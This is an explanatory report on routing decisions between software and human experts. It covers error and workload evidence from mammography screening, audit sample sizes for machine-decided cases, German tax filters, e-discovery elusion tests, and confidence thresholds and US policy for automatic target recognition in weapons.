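If the expert, instead of the router, chooses which cases to hand over, the combination can make more errors than the expert or the machine would alone. In the running example, an expert who kept the cases that felt easy would keep the 7,000 ordinary ones and make 210 errors on them. The machine would make 500 errors on the other 3,000, for a total of 710.

The same rule can also determine which cases the machine hands over. If the machine keeps the 8,000 cases where its confidence is high and hands over the 2,000 ambiguous ones, the total is 430 errors, slightly fewer than the 435 that a confidence cutoff produces with 3,000 readings. The expert is better than the machine on hard cases, so the rule works when the machine delegates but fails when the expert does. An expert who delegated well would hand over the ordinary cases, which the expert finds easiest,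 and could then match the best router's 330 errors. That requires knowing where the machine does better, and people who are overconfident, as Agarwal and colleagues' participants were, will hand over too few cases.

Delegation by the expert also saves less time, because the expert must look at each case before deciding whether to keep it. The PRAIM radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that software had tagged as normal, and 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert. Their choice of software also suggests that people may divide work by convenience instead of accuracy. Letting experts choose still has a benefit that error counts leave out, because an expert who looks at every case can take back one that the machine would have got wrong.

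### Workload and rare errors

The evidence that routing reduces work is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. MASAI cut the number of readings by 44%, from two per woman to about 1.1. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Roy, Sossavi and Molière) reports that systems that sort mammograms by risk consistently halve radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Replacing the second radiologist with software saves less, because people then spend more time settling disagreements between the software and the remaining reader. The paper recommends reporting the share of cancers found, the recall rate and the total number of human readings together.

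Counting readings also overstates the time saved, because easy cases are quicker to read. In PRAIM's AI group, 59% of the scans were tagged normal, and radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on each of the others. Leaving the normal-tagged scans unread would therefore save about 46% of the reading time. In the running example, removing the 7,000 ordinary cases would probably free less than 70% of the expert's day.

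Software that is accurate in one screening programme may be less accurate in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of software working alone and found an average AUC of about 0.89. AUC is the chance that the software scores a scan with cancer higher than one without. For a new programme, the plausible range was 0.73 to 0.96, so a hospital has to test the software on its own patients first.

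A software update can also change the routing. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists would see more of those cancers after the update. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions, so more than half of the women who later developed one would have had a single reader. Many of those cancers may have been invisible at screening.

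Rare severe errors are the hardest to measure. MASAI included almost 106,000 women but had only 175 interval cancers, too few to distinguish a one-third reduction from a modest increase. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer on 45 of the 262,055 scans tagged normal, or about 1.7 per 10,000. A trial would need about 140,000 normal-tagged scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A hospital that tested the system on a few thousand scans would probably see no missed cancers among those tagged normal, whether or not the rate had doubled.

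An average error rate also counts harmless and disastrous mistakes equally. The insurer's one-sided rule made more errors than the machine alone but caused much less harm, so anyone comparing only error rates would have rejected it. Evaluators should therefore set a separate limit on severe errors before the test begins. If the limit is one in 10,000, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets it would take about 30,000 machine-decided cases with no severe errors. None of the live mammography studies left any scans to the software alone, so they provide no direct evidence of how often it would make severe errors if they had.

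## Checking the cases the machine decided

In daily use, no human expert reviews the cases a router gives to the machine, so nobody can tell which of the machine's answers are wrong. In the running example, a confidence cutoff leaves the machine with 8,000 cases, and it gets 270 of them wrong, including 200 unusual ones.

The organisation's existing records can be falsely reassuring. The machine had low confidence on every deferred case, and the expert often disagrees with it on these cases. A manager who studies these disagreements will conclude that the machine errs only when it is unsure, because the records contain no other kind of error. A router retrained on the same records also gets no examples of confident errors, since the machine-decided cases have no labels.

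Later events sometimes expose a wrong machine decision, as when a borrower defaults. Otherwise the organisation has to look for errors itself. It can run random audits, in which people check a random sample of machine-decided cases. It can also allow human-initiated review, in which a person, not the router, asks for a second look at a case.

### How many cases to check

The 8,000 cases include 200 errors on unusual cases, so an auditor who draws a case at random has a 2.5% chance of picking one of these errors. The chance of finding none in n draws is about 0.975ⁿ.

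| Cases checked | Chance of missing every unusual-case error | Chance of finding no errors at all | Highest plausible error rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36% | 25% | 7.2% |
| 120 | 5% | 2% | 2.5% |
| 300 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 1.0% |

The last column uses the exact form of the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent checks turn up no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%. Lonkar gives it as 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 checks, the formula gives the 1% in the table.

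Finding no errors in 40 checks is weak evidence that the machine is accurate. Its true error rate on the 8,000 cases is 3.4%, yet an auditor who checks 40 of them has a one-in-four chance of finding no errors, and that result rules out only error rates above about 7%.

The number of checks matters much more than the share of cases checked. Auditing 2% of the 8,000 cases means 160 checks, which have a less than 2% chance of missing every unusual-case error. A small office with a tenth of the cases and the same error rates would make 16 checks under the same rule, and would have a two in three chance of missing every such error.

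The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Lonkar warns against assuming this for invoices that share a supplier's template, because software that misreads one may misread them all. In the extreme case, checking 300 invoices from 30 suppliers gives only as much information as checking 30 independent invoices, so finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 10%.

An auditor who checks 300 of the 8,000 cases would find about 10 errors. The true error rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 6%, or roughly 130 to 480 errors in total. Halving the width of that range takes four times as many checks.

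Repeated audits can also show that the machine has become less accurate, though not reliably. In the earlier example where the number of unusual cases doubled, the machine's errors rose from 270 to 460, so the auditor would expect 17 errors in 300 checks instead of 10. A manager who investigated whenever a month's audit found 16 or more errors would have about a two in three chance of noticing the change each month, and would have a false alarm about once every 20 months.

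### Checking more where errors are likely

In a stratified sample, auditors divide the cases into groups and draw a set number at random from each. Suppose a novelty check is as good as the imperfect router described earlier, so it flags 1,050 of the machine's cases, 700 of them unusual. The other 6,950 cases include the remaining 300 unusual ones. An auditor who checks 20 flagged and 20 unflagged cases has about a 5% chance of finding no errors on unusual cases. A simple random sample needs 120 checks to do as well.

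The auditor still has to check some unflagged cases, because 60 of the 200 unusual-case errors are among them.

The results need to be weighted before they are used to estimate an error rate. Suppose the auditor checks 60 cases from each group and finds eight errors among the flagged cases and one among the unflagged. Each flagged case in the sample represents 17.5 cases and each unflagged one represents about 116, so the correct estimate is 8 × 17.5 + 1 × 116, or about 256 errors, close to the true 270. Without weighting, nine errors in 120 checks would give an error rate of 7.5%, or 600 errors in the 8,000 cases.

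The stratified sample finds errors on unusual cases more reliably, but it doesn't estimate the total number of errors any better. With 120 checks, the standard error of the estimated total is about 130 errors under either method, since each additional error found among the unflagged cases raises the stratified estimate by 116.

The groups can also reflect how much harm an error does. An insurer could check a larger share of refusals or expensive claims and weight the results in the same way. Every case must keep some chance of selection, because the audit reveals nothing about a group it never samples.

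### Auditors who make mistakes

These calculations assume that the auditor always knows the right answer. Human readers often don't, and the best-known evidence comes from lawyers searching for documents relevant to a lawsuit. In a 2014 opinion, New York federal judge Denise Cote cited a 2011 article by Grossman and Cormack, which reported that people reading every document had found 25% to 80% of the relevant ones, while reviews assisted by software had found 67% to 86%.

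Suppose the expert in the running example audits all 8,000 cases the machine decided, each a yes-or-no question, with the usual error rates of 3% on ordinary cases and 10% on unusual ones. If the expert's errors are independent of the machine's, the expert would object to 248 of the machine's 270 errors, but also to 288 of its correct answers. The machine's apparent error rate would be 6.7%, about twice the true rate.

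A second reader can settle the disagreements with little extra work, since an audit of 120 cases would produce only about eight. The second reading removes most of the false objections but not the 22 errors that the first reader accepted. If the expert and the machine tend to misread the same cases, the number of accepted errors will be higher.

Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, are more optimistic about fallible assessors. They argue that a well-designed random sample with independent assessment allows a fair comparison of competing review methods even when human judgement is uncertain. Their argument is more convincing for comparing routers than for measuring a single router's error rate. An auditor who wrongly objects to 3% of correct answers does so under every router, so the better router will usually still come out ahead, but its measured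 error rate will be too high.

The Serengeti experiment suggests that auditors are also less likely to catch the machine's mistakes when they can see its answers. If an expert who doesn't see the answers catches nine in ten errors on unusual cases, an audit of 120 cases has about a 7% chance of missing every such error. If seeing the answers makes the expert accept half of the errors they would have caught, the chance rises to 26%.

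The safest arrangement is for the auditor to record an answer before seeing the machine's, without knowing which cases belong to the audit. An organisation can do this by mixing unmarked audit cases into the deferred cases sent to the expert.

### The German tax rule

German law requires random audits of automated tax decisions. The Taxation Modernization Act, which took effect on 1 January 2017, allowed fully automated tax assessments, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. A program called a risk filter looks for signs of an incorrect return and passes suspicious returns to officials. According to a research note from the Bundestag (2026), tax offices have a duty to investigate the facts of each case themselves, including facts that favour the taxpayer. The law allows the filter on conditions meant to preserve that duty.

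Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code, in the English translation published by juris, sets these minimum conditions:

- Officials must fully review a sufficient number of randomly selected cases.
- Officials must review the cases that the filter flags.
- Officials must be able to select other cases for full review.
- Regular reviews must determine whether the system is meeting its objectives.

A router that met only the second condition would be an ordinary deferral system. The other conditions add random audits, human-initiated review and a check on the system as a whole. But the code does not define "a sufficient number", and it bars publication of the filter's details if that could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation.

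*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), by the state audit office of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), examines how local tax offices followed the rule. It reports that the state cut its random quota from 3% of cases to 2%, the level in other states, starting with 2018 returns. The state's tax offices make more than 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, so the cut reduced the sample from about 39,000 to 26,000. Either number is more than enough to estimate the state's overall error rate.

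The quality of the checks was a much bigger problem. The auditors found flaws in 293 of 488 randomly selected assessments (60%). Officials had checked these cases no more thoroughly than cases where they only had to respond to specific warnings from the filter. They had taken steps to establish the facts in only one case in five, and had skipped simple checks, such as verifying the distance between home and work, even when the taxpayer's figures were doubtful. The auditors also counted cases where officials had not asked enough questions, so the 60% is not the rate of wrong tax bills. But the tax on the 488 assessments was more than €175,000 too low in total, an average of about €360 each.

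This also undermined the review of the filter. Joint federal and state working groups use the random cases to decide how to change the filter's rules, so if officials miss an error in one of these cases, the groups will think the filter handled it correctly. In almost 40% of the cases the auditors examined, officials had also recorded the taxpayer's original figures incorrectly and had not marked their later changes as changes.

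The state tax administration replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them in the purpose of random selection, and that they were now changing more returns. The auditors also wanted written instructions that officials should check every item regardless of amount, request the necessary receipts and not accept figures just because they seem plausible. They wanted supervisors to sign off the random cases too, but the administration said this did not fit a national sign-off system still in development.

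### Sampling the discarded documents

American lawyers use a similar test for a different reason. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands of emails and files. Technology-assisted review, as Grossman and Cormack explain, can use an algorithm that learns to identify relevant documents from examples that people have labelled. Nobody reads the documents that the software scores as irrelevant, which are called the discard pile or null set.

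An elusion test checks a random sample of that pile. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, defines the sample as drawn from all documents not slated for production or human review. The share of relevant documents in the sample, called the elusion rate, estimates the share in the whole pile. Lawyers like the test because it doesn't require a large random sample of the whole collection, which is burdensome to collect when relevant documents are rare.

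The vendor Reveal describes the steps in its manual, *Evaluate Classifier*. The user searches for untagged documents that score between zero and the cutoff, which is 70 in the manual's example. The user then draws a sample based on a chosen confidence level and margin of error, and people read the sampled documents. If the elusion rate is too high, the user retrains the classifier.

A court can also order the test. In *O2COOL v. Deal Genius*, a federal court in Illinois ordered Deal Genius in January 2023 to search its emails again. According to the ruling on FindLaw, the company then had to review a sample of the documents that had not matched the search queries. Search terms, rather than a trained model, had excluded those documents, but the test works the same way.

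A search can miss many relevant documents even when its elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is low. Suppose the software discards 90,000 of 100,000 documents, and people find 900 relevant ones among the rest. Sampling the discarded documents with 95% confidence and a 5% margin of error takes about 385 documents. If none of the 385 is relevant, the true elusion rate could still be about 0.8%, which would leave about 700 relevant documents among those discarded. The search could therefore have found as few as 900 of 1,600 relevant documents, or 56%.

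ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that testing only the discard pile can overestimate recall, the share of relevant documents found. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant and those they marked as irrelevant. Mixing these samples also helps because someone who knows that software rejected every document in a sample expects to find nothing, whereas in a mixed sample they have to judge each one. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same risk that a validation sample's design determines its result without anyone noticing.

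The test also works for routing, with one change. In document review, the only error in the discard pile is a relevant document the software missed. A machine that decides insurance claims can wrongly refuse a claim or wrongly grant one, so an auditor has to sample both the refused and the granted claims and report the results separately.

### Who can reopen a case

Random audits measure how often the machine is wrong, but they are an inefficient way to check for a problem that someone already suspects. If an officer notices an odd kind of claim and the machine gets about a fifth of those claims wrong, the officer can check 20 of them with only about a 1% chance of finding no errors. A random audit would need about 180 checks to do as well.

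However, cases that an officer picks can't be used to estimate the machine's overall error rate. If four of the 20 are wrong, the machine isn't necessarily wrong on 20% of all its cases. Instead, the next stratified audit should include a new group based on the officer's finding.

The officer needs to be able to search the machine-decided cases as well as the deferred ones, with enough time to do it. For each case, Lonkar recommends showing the reviewer the machine's answer, the part of the original document it came from, the machine's confidence and the results of any consistency checks. The reviewer must be able to reject the machine's reading without losing the original evidence. The system should also record what the reviewer did, when and why. The organisation also needs to know which model version and cutoff were in use when the case was decided, so that it can trace errors later.

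The affected person often knows facts that the machine and the officer don't have. The German Fiscal Code lets taxpayers raise such facts before the decision. A tax return that could lead to a fully automated assessment must include a field where the taxpayer can explain why an official should process it. If the taxpayer fills it in, the assessment is not fully automated. The Legal 500's *Tax Disputes* (2025), a guide for lawyers, advises taxpayers to explain discrepancies in the return's free-text fields.

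The tax notice must state how, by when and to which authority the taxpayer can object. To object, the taxpayer also needs the facts the machine relied on, because someone who sees only the result can't tell whether the machine misread a payslip.

Appeals alone miss most errors, partly because people who gain from a mistake don't complain. In the Rhineland-Palatinate sample, errors that set tax too low came to more than €184,000, while those that set it too high came to almost €9,000, so taxpayers had a financial reason to contest only about 5% of the money involved. German law requires taxpayers to report an error in their own return if they later realise that it lowered their tax, but they can't report a mistake they never notice.

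People harmed by a mistake often don't complain either. Senator Becker cited a rate of fewer than two appeals per 1,000 denied claims. At that rate, the insurer's 1,020 refusals of ordinary requests would lead to about two appeals. The two patients who appealed might not be among the 20 whom the machine wrongly refused, and nobody would appeal the 50 false grants. If neither appeal succeeded, the insurer could not tell whether the machine had made 20 mistakes or 200.

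Outside auditors have no stake in the result and can look at errors in both directions. The Rhineland-Palatinate auditors had access to the files and redid the work, so they could show that the tax offices' own checks were poor. An outside auditor needs the original data and a record of every later change, and missing records count as a finding. An opposing party in a lawsuit has less access, but it can ask a court to order an elusion test, as O2COOL's case shows.

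### After a bad audit

An organisation should decide what result counts as bad before anyone sees the audit, since it is easy to excuse a number afterwards. Suppose it sets a limit of 5% on the machine's error rate and checks 300 cases. If it finds eight or fewer errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. If it finds 23 or more, it can be equally confident that the rate is above the limit. If the count falls in between, it needs a larger sample. It should fix the size of that sample in advance too, because an organisation that keeps sampling until the result looks good will eventually get a good result.

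The machine in the running example would pass outright less than a third of the time, even though its true error rate is 3.4%. A single limit for all cases also hides the main problem, which is the machine's high error rate on unusual cases. The 300 checks would include about 37 unusual cases, with seven or eight errors among them. If the true error rate on unusual cases were 5%, seven or more errors would occur less than 1% of the time. The organisation therefore needs a limit for each kind of case. But if it tests 20 kinds at once with 95% confidence, it should expect about one false alarm per audit and check again before acting.

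Moving the threshold is the easiest response, and it works when the errors are concentrated just above the cutoff. The unusual cases are not in that range, as the table shows. The table's third row assumes that the organisation sends cases flagged by the imperfect novelty check to the expert.

| Response | Cases the expert reads | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 2,000 | 430 |
| Raise the cutoff to defer 800 more cases | 2,800 | 434 |
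| Send flagged cases to the expert | 3,050 | 367 |
| Suspend the machine completely | 10,000 | 470 |

Raising the cutoff makes the expert read 40% more cases and gets slightly worse results. Someone has to read the errors to find out what they have in common before choosing a response. The Rhineland-Palatinate auditors criticised the state's analysts for relying mainly on the average extra tax from the random checks, which doesn't show why officials had changed a return.

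Retraining the router takes longer and uses the audited cases as training data. These cases have verified answers from the part of the work where the router had no labels, so it can learn from them about unusual cases. They are then no longer a fair test of the new router, which has to be tested on a fresh sample.

Suspending the machine completely is the worst option in the table, even before counting the delays. The expert would have five times as many cases to read and might be out of practice on the ordinary ones. Suspending it only for the kind of case where it failed is usually better. Complete suspension makes sense when nobody can find the source of the errors, when a software update has made earlier audits outdated, or when the errors are so harmful that even a few more are unacceptable. Lonkar's rule is that the machine should not decide cases on its own if no threshold keeps critical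 errors within their limits.

Someone also needs the power to insist on a response. In Bavaria, where the state audit office (Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof) had criticised the same kind of tax filter, the state parliament resolved in May 2022 that the government should fix the filter's flaws and report back by the end of November. According to the audit office, the parliament also asked for a review of whether to keep the model that sorts taxpayers into risk classes. The finance ministry replied on the deadline, with an answer that covered quality-assurance teams for the random cases.

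The organisation also has to correct the wrong decisions the machine has already made. An audit finds only some of them, so the organisation has to search for other cases with the same fault and reopen them, starting with those that harmed someone. The time for this may be limited. In Germany, for example, a tax office can generally change an income tax assessment for only four years, or five if the taxpayer recklessly understated the tax and ten if they evaded it.

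## Confidence thresholds in automatic target recognition

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software searches radar images, photographs or other sensor data for objects such as tanks and tries to identify them. Limits on what software may do unchecked matter more in war than in tax, because an army can't undo the destruction of the wrong vehicle, while a tax office has years to reopen a wrong assessment. ATR raises the same threshold problem as insurance or medicine, with two complications. Real targets are usually a small share of the objects a sensor passes over, and an opponent is trying to fool the software.

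### Declaring a target or declining to

A declaration is the software's report that an object is a target. A person examines each declaration before anyone acts on it in aided (or assisted) target recognition, but not in fully automatic recognition.

In the early 2000s, the leaders of the US Air Force asked its Scientific Advisory Board how far the service could move from assisted to automatic recognition. The board's report, *Automatic Target Recognition* (Dougherty, 2005), found nothing that would soon produce a fully automatic recogniser, and described the technology as "an aid to, but not a substitute for, human judgment". Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the board's view of accuracy is out of date. But sensors still collect more images than analysts can study, which was the board's reason for using the software.

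The software can also make no declaration when its evidence is weak, which is Chow's reject option again. An insurer's router sends every deferred request to an expert, but an object left undeclared after a radar sweep of a large area may get a second look from an analyst or another sensor, or no second look at all. If it gets none, the effect is the same as declaring it harmless. An accuracy figure for the declarations therefore means little without the share of real targets that the software passed over.

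### What the score should measure

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, have twice criticised the field for neglecting confidence. *An informative confidence metric for ATR* (2003), which dealt with radar images, argued that most researchers had concentrated on declarations and had "generally overlooked or ignored" the need to attach a reliability estimate to each one. In *Confidence Assessment for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), Richards still called confidence an "often-neglected function" of these systems.

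Richards gives two reasons for the neglect. It is hard to work out how certain an identification is, and few people have thought carefully about what a confidence number should represent. In his account, confidence expresses how certain an identification is compared with the other things the object could be. Suppose an image matches the software's stored pattern for a tank very well, but matches the pattern for a fuel truck almost as well. The match score is high, but the confidence should be close to 50%. The software also has to allow for objects it has no pattern for.

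The 2003 paper also showed that two systems that look alike can differ in whether they can identify anything with high confidence. Suppose two well-calibrated systems are each right on 90% of their declarations. One gives every declaration 90% confidence, while the other gives 99% to four in five declarations and 54% to the rest. A commander who wants to act only above 95% confidence can use the second system for most objects and the first for none, although the two would score the same on an accuracy test.

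Richards proposes measuring a system's behaviour in advance and using those measurements in a simple calculation each time the system makes a declaration. The Sandia papers may overstate the neglect, since they offered their own remedies and neither surveys the field. But their complaint fits how buyers usually judge such systems, by the number of targets found and false alarms raised.

### A hundred targets among 10,000 objects

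Suppose a sensor passes over 10,000 objects, 100 of which are real targets. The software finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900 objects. It makes 95 correct declarations and 99 false ones, so only 49% of its declarations are correct.

The result depends heavily on how common targets are.

| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Correct declarations | False declarations | Share of declarations that are right |
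|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 100 | 9% |

The software is 95 times as likely to flag a given target as a given non-target, so a flag multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 95. If half the objects are targets, a flag raises the odds from 1:1 to 95:1. If one in a hundred is a target, it raises them from 1:99 to 95:99, slightly worse than even.

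A confidence score can be right in a test and wrong in the field, even though the software and its error rates are the same. A developer who tests on equal numbers of targets and other objects may find that 99% of declarations are right and set the score to 99%. If only 1 in 100 objects in the field is a target, half of the declarations with that score will be false. Correcting this calibration failure requires an estimate of how common targets are in the area, which the sensor doesn't supply.

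If one object in 100 is a target, 99% of the software's target declarations will be right only if it mistakenly flags no more than about one in 10,000 non-targets. Showing this with 95% confidence would take a test on roughly 31,000 independent non-targets with no false flags. Thousands of images of the same few trucks in the same field would not be independent.

A person can also change how common targets are in the search area by choosing where the software looks. Dougherty describes targeting as strictly a human decision: a person designates an object, perhaps one that software picked out. Software then helps a weapon find that object again. The search area is now so small that false alarms are unlikely, so engineers can set the software to miss as little as possible. Error rates that make a wide search unreliable may be acceptable in this smaller area.

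### Camouflage, new terrain and decoys

Dougherty explains that these systems compare incoming data with a stored library, and their performance depends directly on how complete the library is. A target looks different from each angle and in each configuration, and the background varies too. The report found that no single sensor could reliably detect all kinds of target through camouflage and deception. It also listed cities, weather, moving targets and bomb debris among the complications. Today's neural networks learn patterns from examples instead of using a stored library, but they also depend on which examples the developer collected.

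Camouflage mostly lowers confidence scores because it makes a tank resemble its surroundings. When the score falls below the threshold, the software makes no declaration, so a higher threshold causes it to miss more hidden tanks. Lowering the threshold recovers some of them but also produces many more false alarms.

New terrain can raise or lower scores. Software trained on desert images may mistake an unfamiliar farm building for a vehicle, or miss a real vehicle among trees. New terrain also changes how common targets are, so the old scores would be wrong even if the software recognised every object as well as before.

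Deception is harder to handle because a decoy is built to look like a target, and a good one may score higher than a real tank covered in mud. Suppose a strict threshold lets the software find 60 of the 100 real targets and falsely flag one other object, so that 98% of its declarations are right. If the opponent adds 50 decoys that all pass the threshold, that share falls to 54%, though the scores look the same as before. Raising the threshold further might remove muddy tanks before it removes decoys.

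The statistical guarantees described earlier assume that future cases come from the same population as the test cases. In medicine this assumption fails by accident when a hospital's patients change, but in war an opponent has a strong reason to make it fail and learns from each attack which disguises work. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of a weapon's reliability than of a medical scanner's.

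### Cueing, nominating and engaging

A threshold can determine whether the software draws an operator's attention to an object (cueing), proposes it for attack (nominating) or lets a weapon attack it (engaging). The table shows the results of applying an invented threshold for each use to the same 10,000 objects, with either a careful operator, who rejects nine in ten false declarations, or one who approves everything.

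| What the threshold permits | Real targets declared | False declarations | Share right | False ones left by a careful operator | False ones left if the operator approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | 95 | 99 | 49% | 10 | 99 |
| Nominating | 80 | 10 | 89% | 1 | 10 |
| Engaging | 60 | 1 | 98% | No operator | No operator |

A system can be a good cueing tool even if half the objects it flags are not targets. An analyst who reviews 194 flagged objects instead of all 10,000 avoids most of the work and still judges each flagged object. However, the analyst has no chance to notice the five targets the software missed, or to learn what the unflagged objects look like.

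When software nominates a target, the operator can still refuse it, but the software has already presented the object as one to attack. Whether the operator can meaningfully refuse depends on having enough time, access to the original evidence and the freedom to say no, as it does for insurance reviewers. The higher accuracy at this threshold also discourages scrutiny, because nine in ten proposals are right and an operator who approves them all will seldom see a reason to stop.

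An operator can also make the same mistakes as the software. If a decoy fools both, the operator's review does not correct the error, and the table overstates the careful operator's performance. An operator adds more by using information the software lacked, such as a radio report that friendly troops have moved into the area, than by looking at the same image again.

When the threshold permits engagement, people make their decisions earlier, by choosing the area, the period, the kind of target and whether to switch the weapon on. These choices largely determine the weapon's accuracy because they determine how common targets are among the objects it encounters. With the error rates from the first example, 99% of its declarations are correct if a commander sends it where half the objects are targets, but only 49% are correct where one in 100 is a target. If the system allows supervision, a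 person may also be able to stop an attack, given enough time to understand it.

The right threshold also depends on the harm from a missed target. Software that defends a ship against incoming missiles can reasonably use a lower threshold than software that searches a countryside for trucks, because a missed missile may sink the ship and few harmless objects fly straight at it. A single threshold for all weapons would be too high for the ship or too low for the countryside.

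### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define that phrase.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Software that only cues or nominates targets therefore counts as semi-autonomous, regardless of its error rate.

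Engineers must test the system in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries" who take countermeasures, which covers decoys and camouflage. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator before continuing. This deferral rule is triggered by limits on time, place or other conditions rather than by a confidence score.

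Testing continues after the weapon enters service. The department must collect data, check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for new tests. Developers must also show they can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can and can't do.

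Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering in the first and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A weapon needs a new review if its developer substantially changes its algorithms, targets or intended operating environment.

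Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they target equipment, not people, and defend a base, a ship or an uncrewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

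The directive doesn't set a confidence level, a false alarm rate or a maximum number of mistaken attacks. It tells the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the department expects numbers to exist, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them. It also explains that minimising failures means reducing them to acceptable levels while meeting the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. In selective prediction terms, the department won't accept a system that avoids errors by never making a decision, but the directive doesn't specify which combination of errors and coverage is acceptable.

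The lack of one universal figure is defensible, given the examples of the ship and the countryside. A required limit on mistaken attacks, set before testing begins for each weapon, kind of terrain and stated frequency of real targets, would be more useful. The directive already requires testing to a standard that matches the consequences of an unintended attack, so the department could impose such limits without rewriting it.

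The 2023 text may no longer be in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, told the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline of 3 September 2026. The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to the rapid use of AI and for systems that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A supervisor could have that ability without approving any attack in advance.

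Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to warn that a hasty revision could lead to deaths among American troops, allies and civilians. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by targeting recommendations from software that isn't part of a weapon. The 2023 text excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so software that only nominates targets might fall outside it, even if operators approve nearly everything on its list.

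### The Pentagon's reading and its critics

The department holds that people can exercise judgment without controlling every attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard for human judgment was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. The standard requires the people who authorise and use a weapon to follow the law of war, safety rules and military doctrine, but it does not require an operator to control the weapon constantly.

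This argument is strong where a person could only make things worse. If dozens of missiles approach a ship at once, an operator who has to approve each interception may be too slow. The people who chose, tested and switched on the system have still exercised judgment about a situation they understood well.

A commander's choice of target provides weaker control when the situation changes after the decision. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a specific group that an operator selected, and its glossary excludes a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. It is unclear whether the scattered tanks are still the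 same group. If the drones search for individual tanks, their confidence threshold helps determine which ones are attacked, although the commander was supposed to make that choice.

Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to settle such questions. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and it has since argued for a legal requirement of meaningful human control, a concept on which there are several competing theories. In its 2015 report on responsibility, *Mind the Gap*, it argued that a court could rarely convict an operator for an attack the operator could neither foresee nor prevent, and that victims would struggle to win a case against the manufacturer.

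The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care, and NSPM-11 likewise holds commanders responsible. But naming a responsible person doesn't establish whether that person was careless. If a commander knew that a weapon's declarations were right 49% of the time in that kind of area, investigators could judge the decision against that rate. If nobody measured the rate, the commander can plausibly say that the mistake was unforeseeable. The absence of published thresholds therefore weakens the Pentagon's case that people remain accountable.

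A threshold alone would not satisfy all the critics. Some object to any machine that selects a person to kill, even one that is right 99.9% of the time. A rule based on this moral objection would prohibit even autonomous weapons that test well, which a rule based on accuracy would allow.

### What is on record about use

Public evidence about how militaries use these systems is limited, and manufacturers and governments dispute some of it. According to Just Security, a 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, where a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, pursued retreating fighters and supply convoys without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator performs its precision strikes.

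How people use a weapon can differ from what it is capable of. Altius drones, made by the American defence company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack each target. This requirement is a policy, which a military could drop without changing the drone. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

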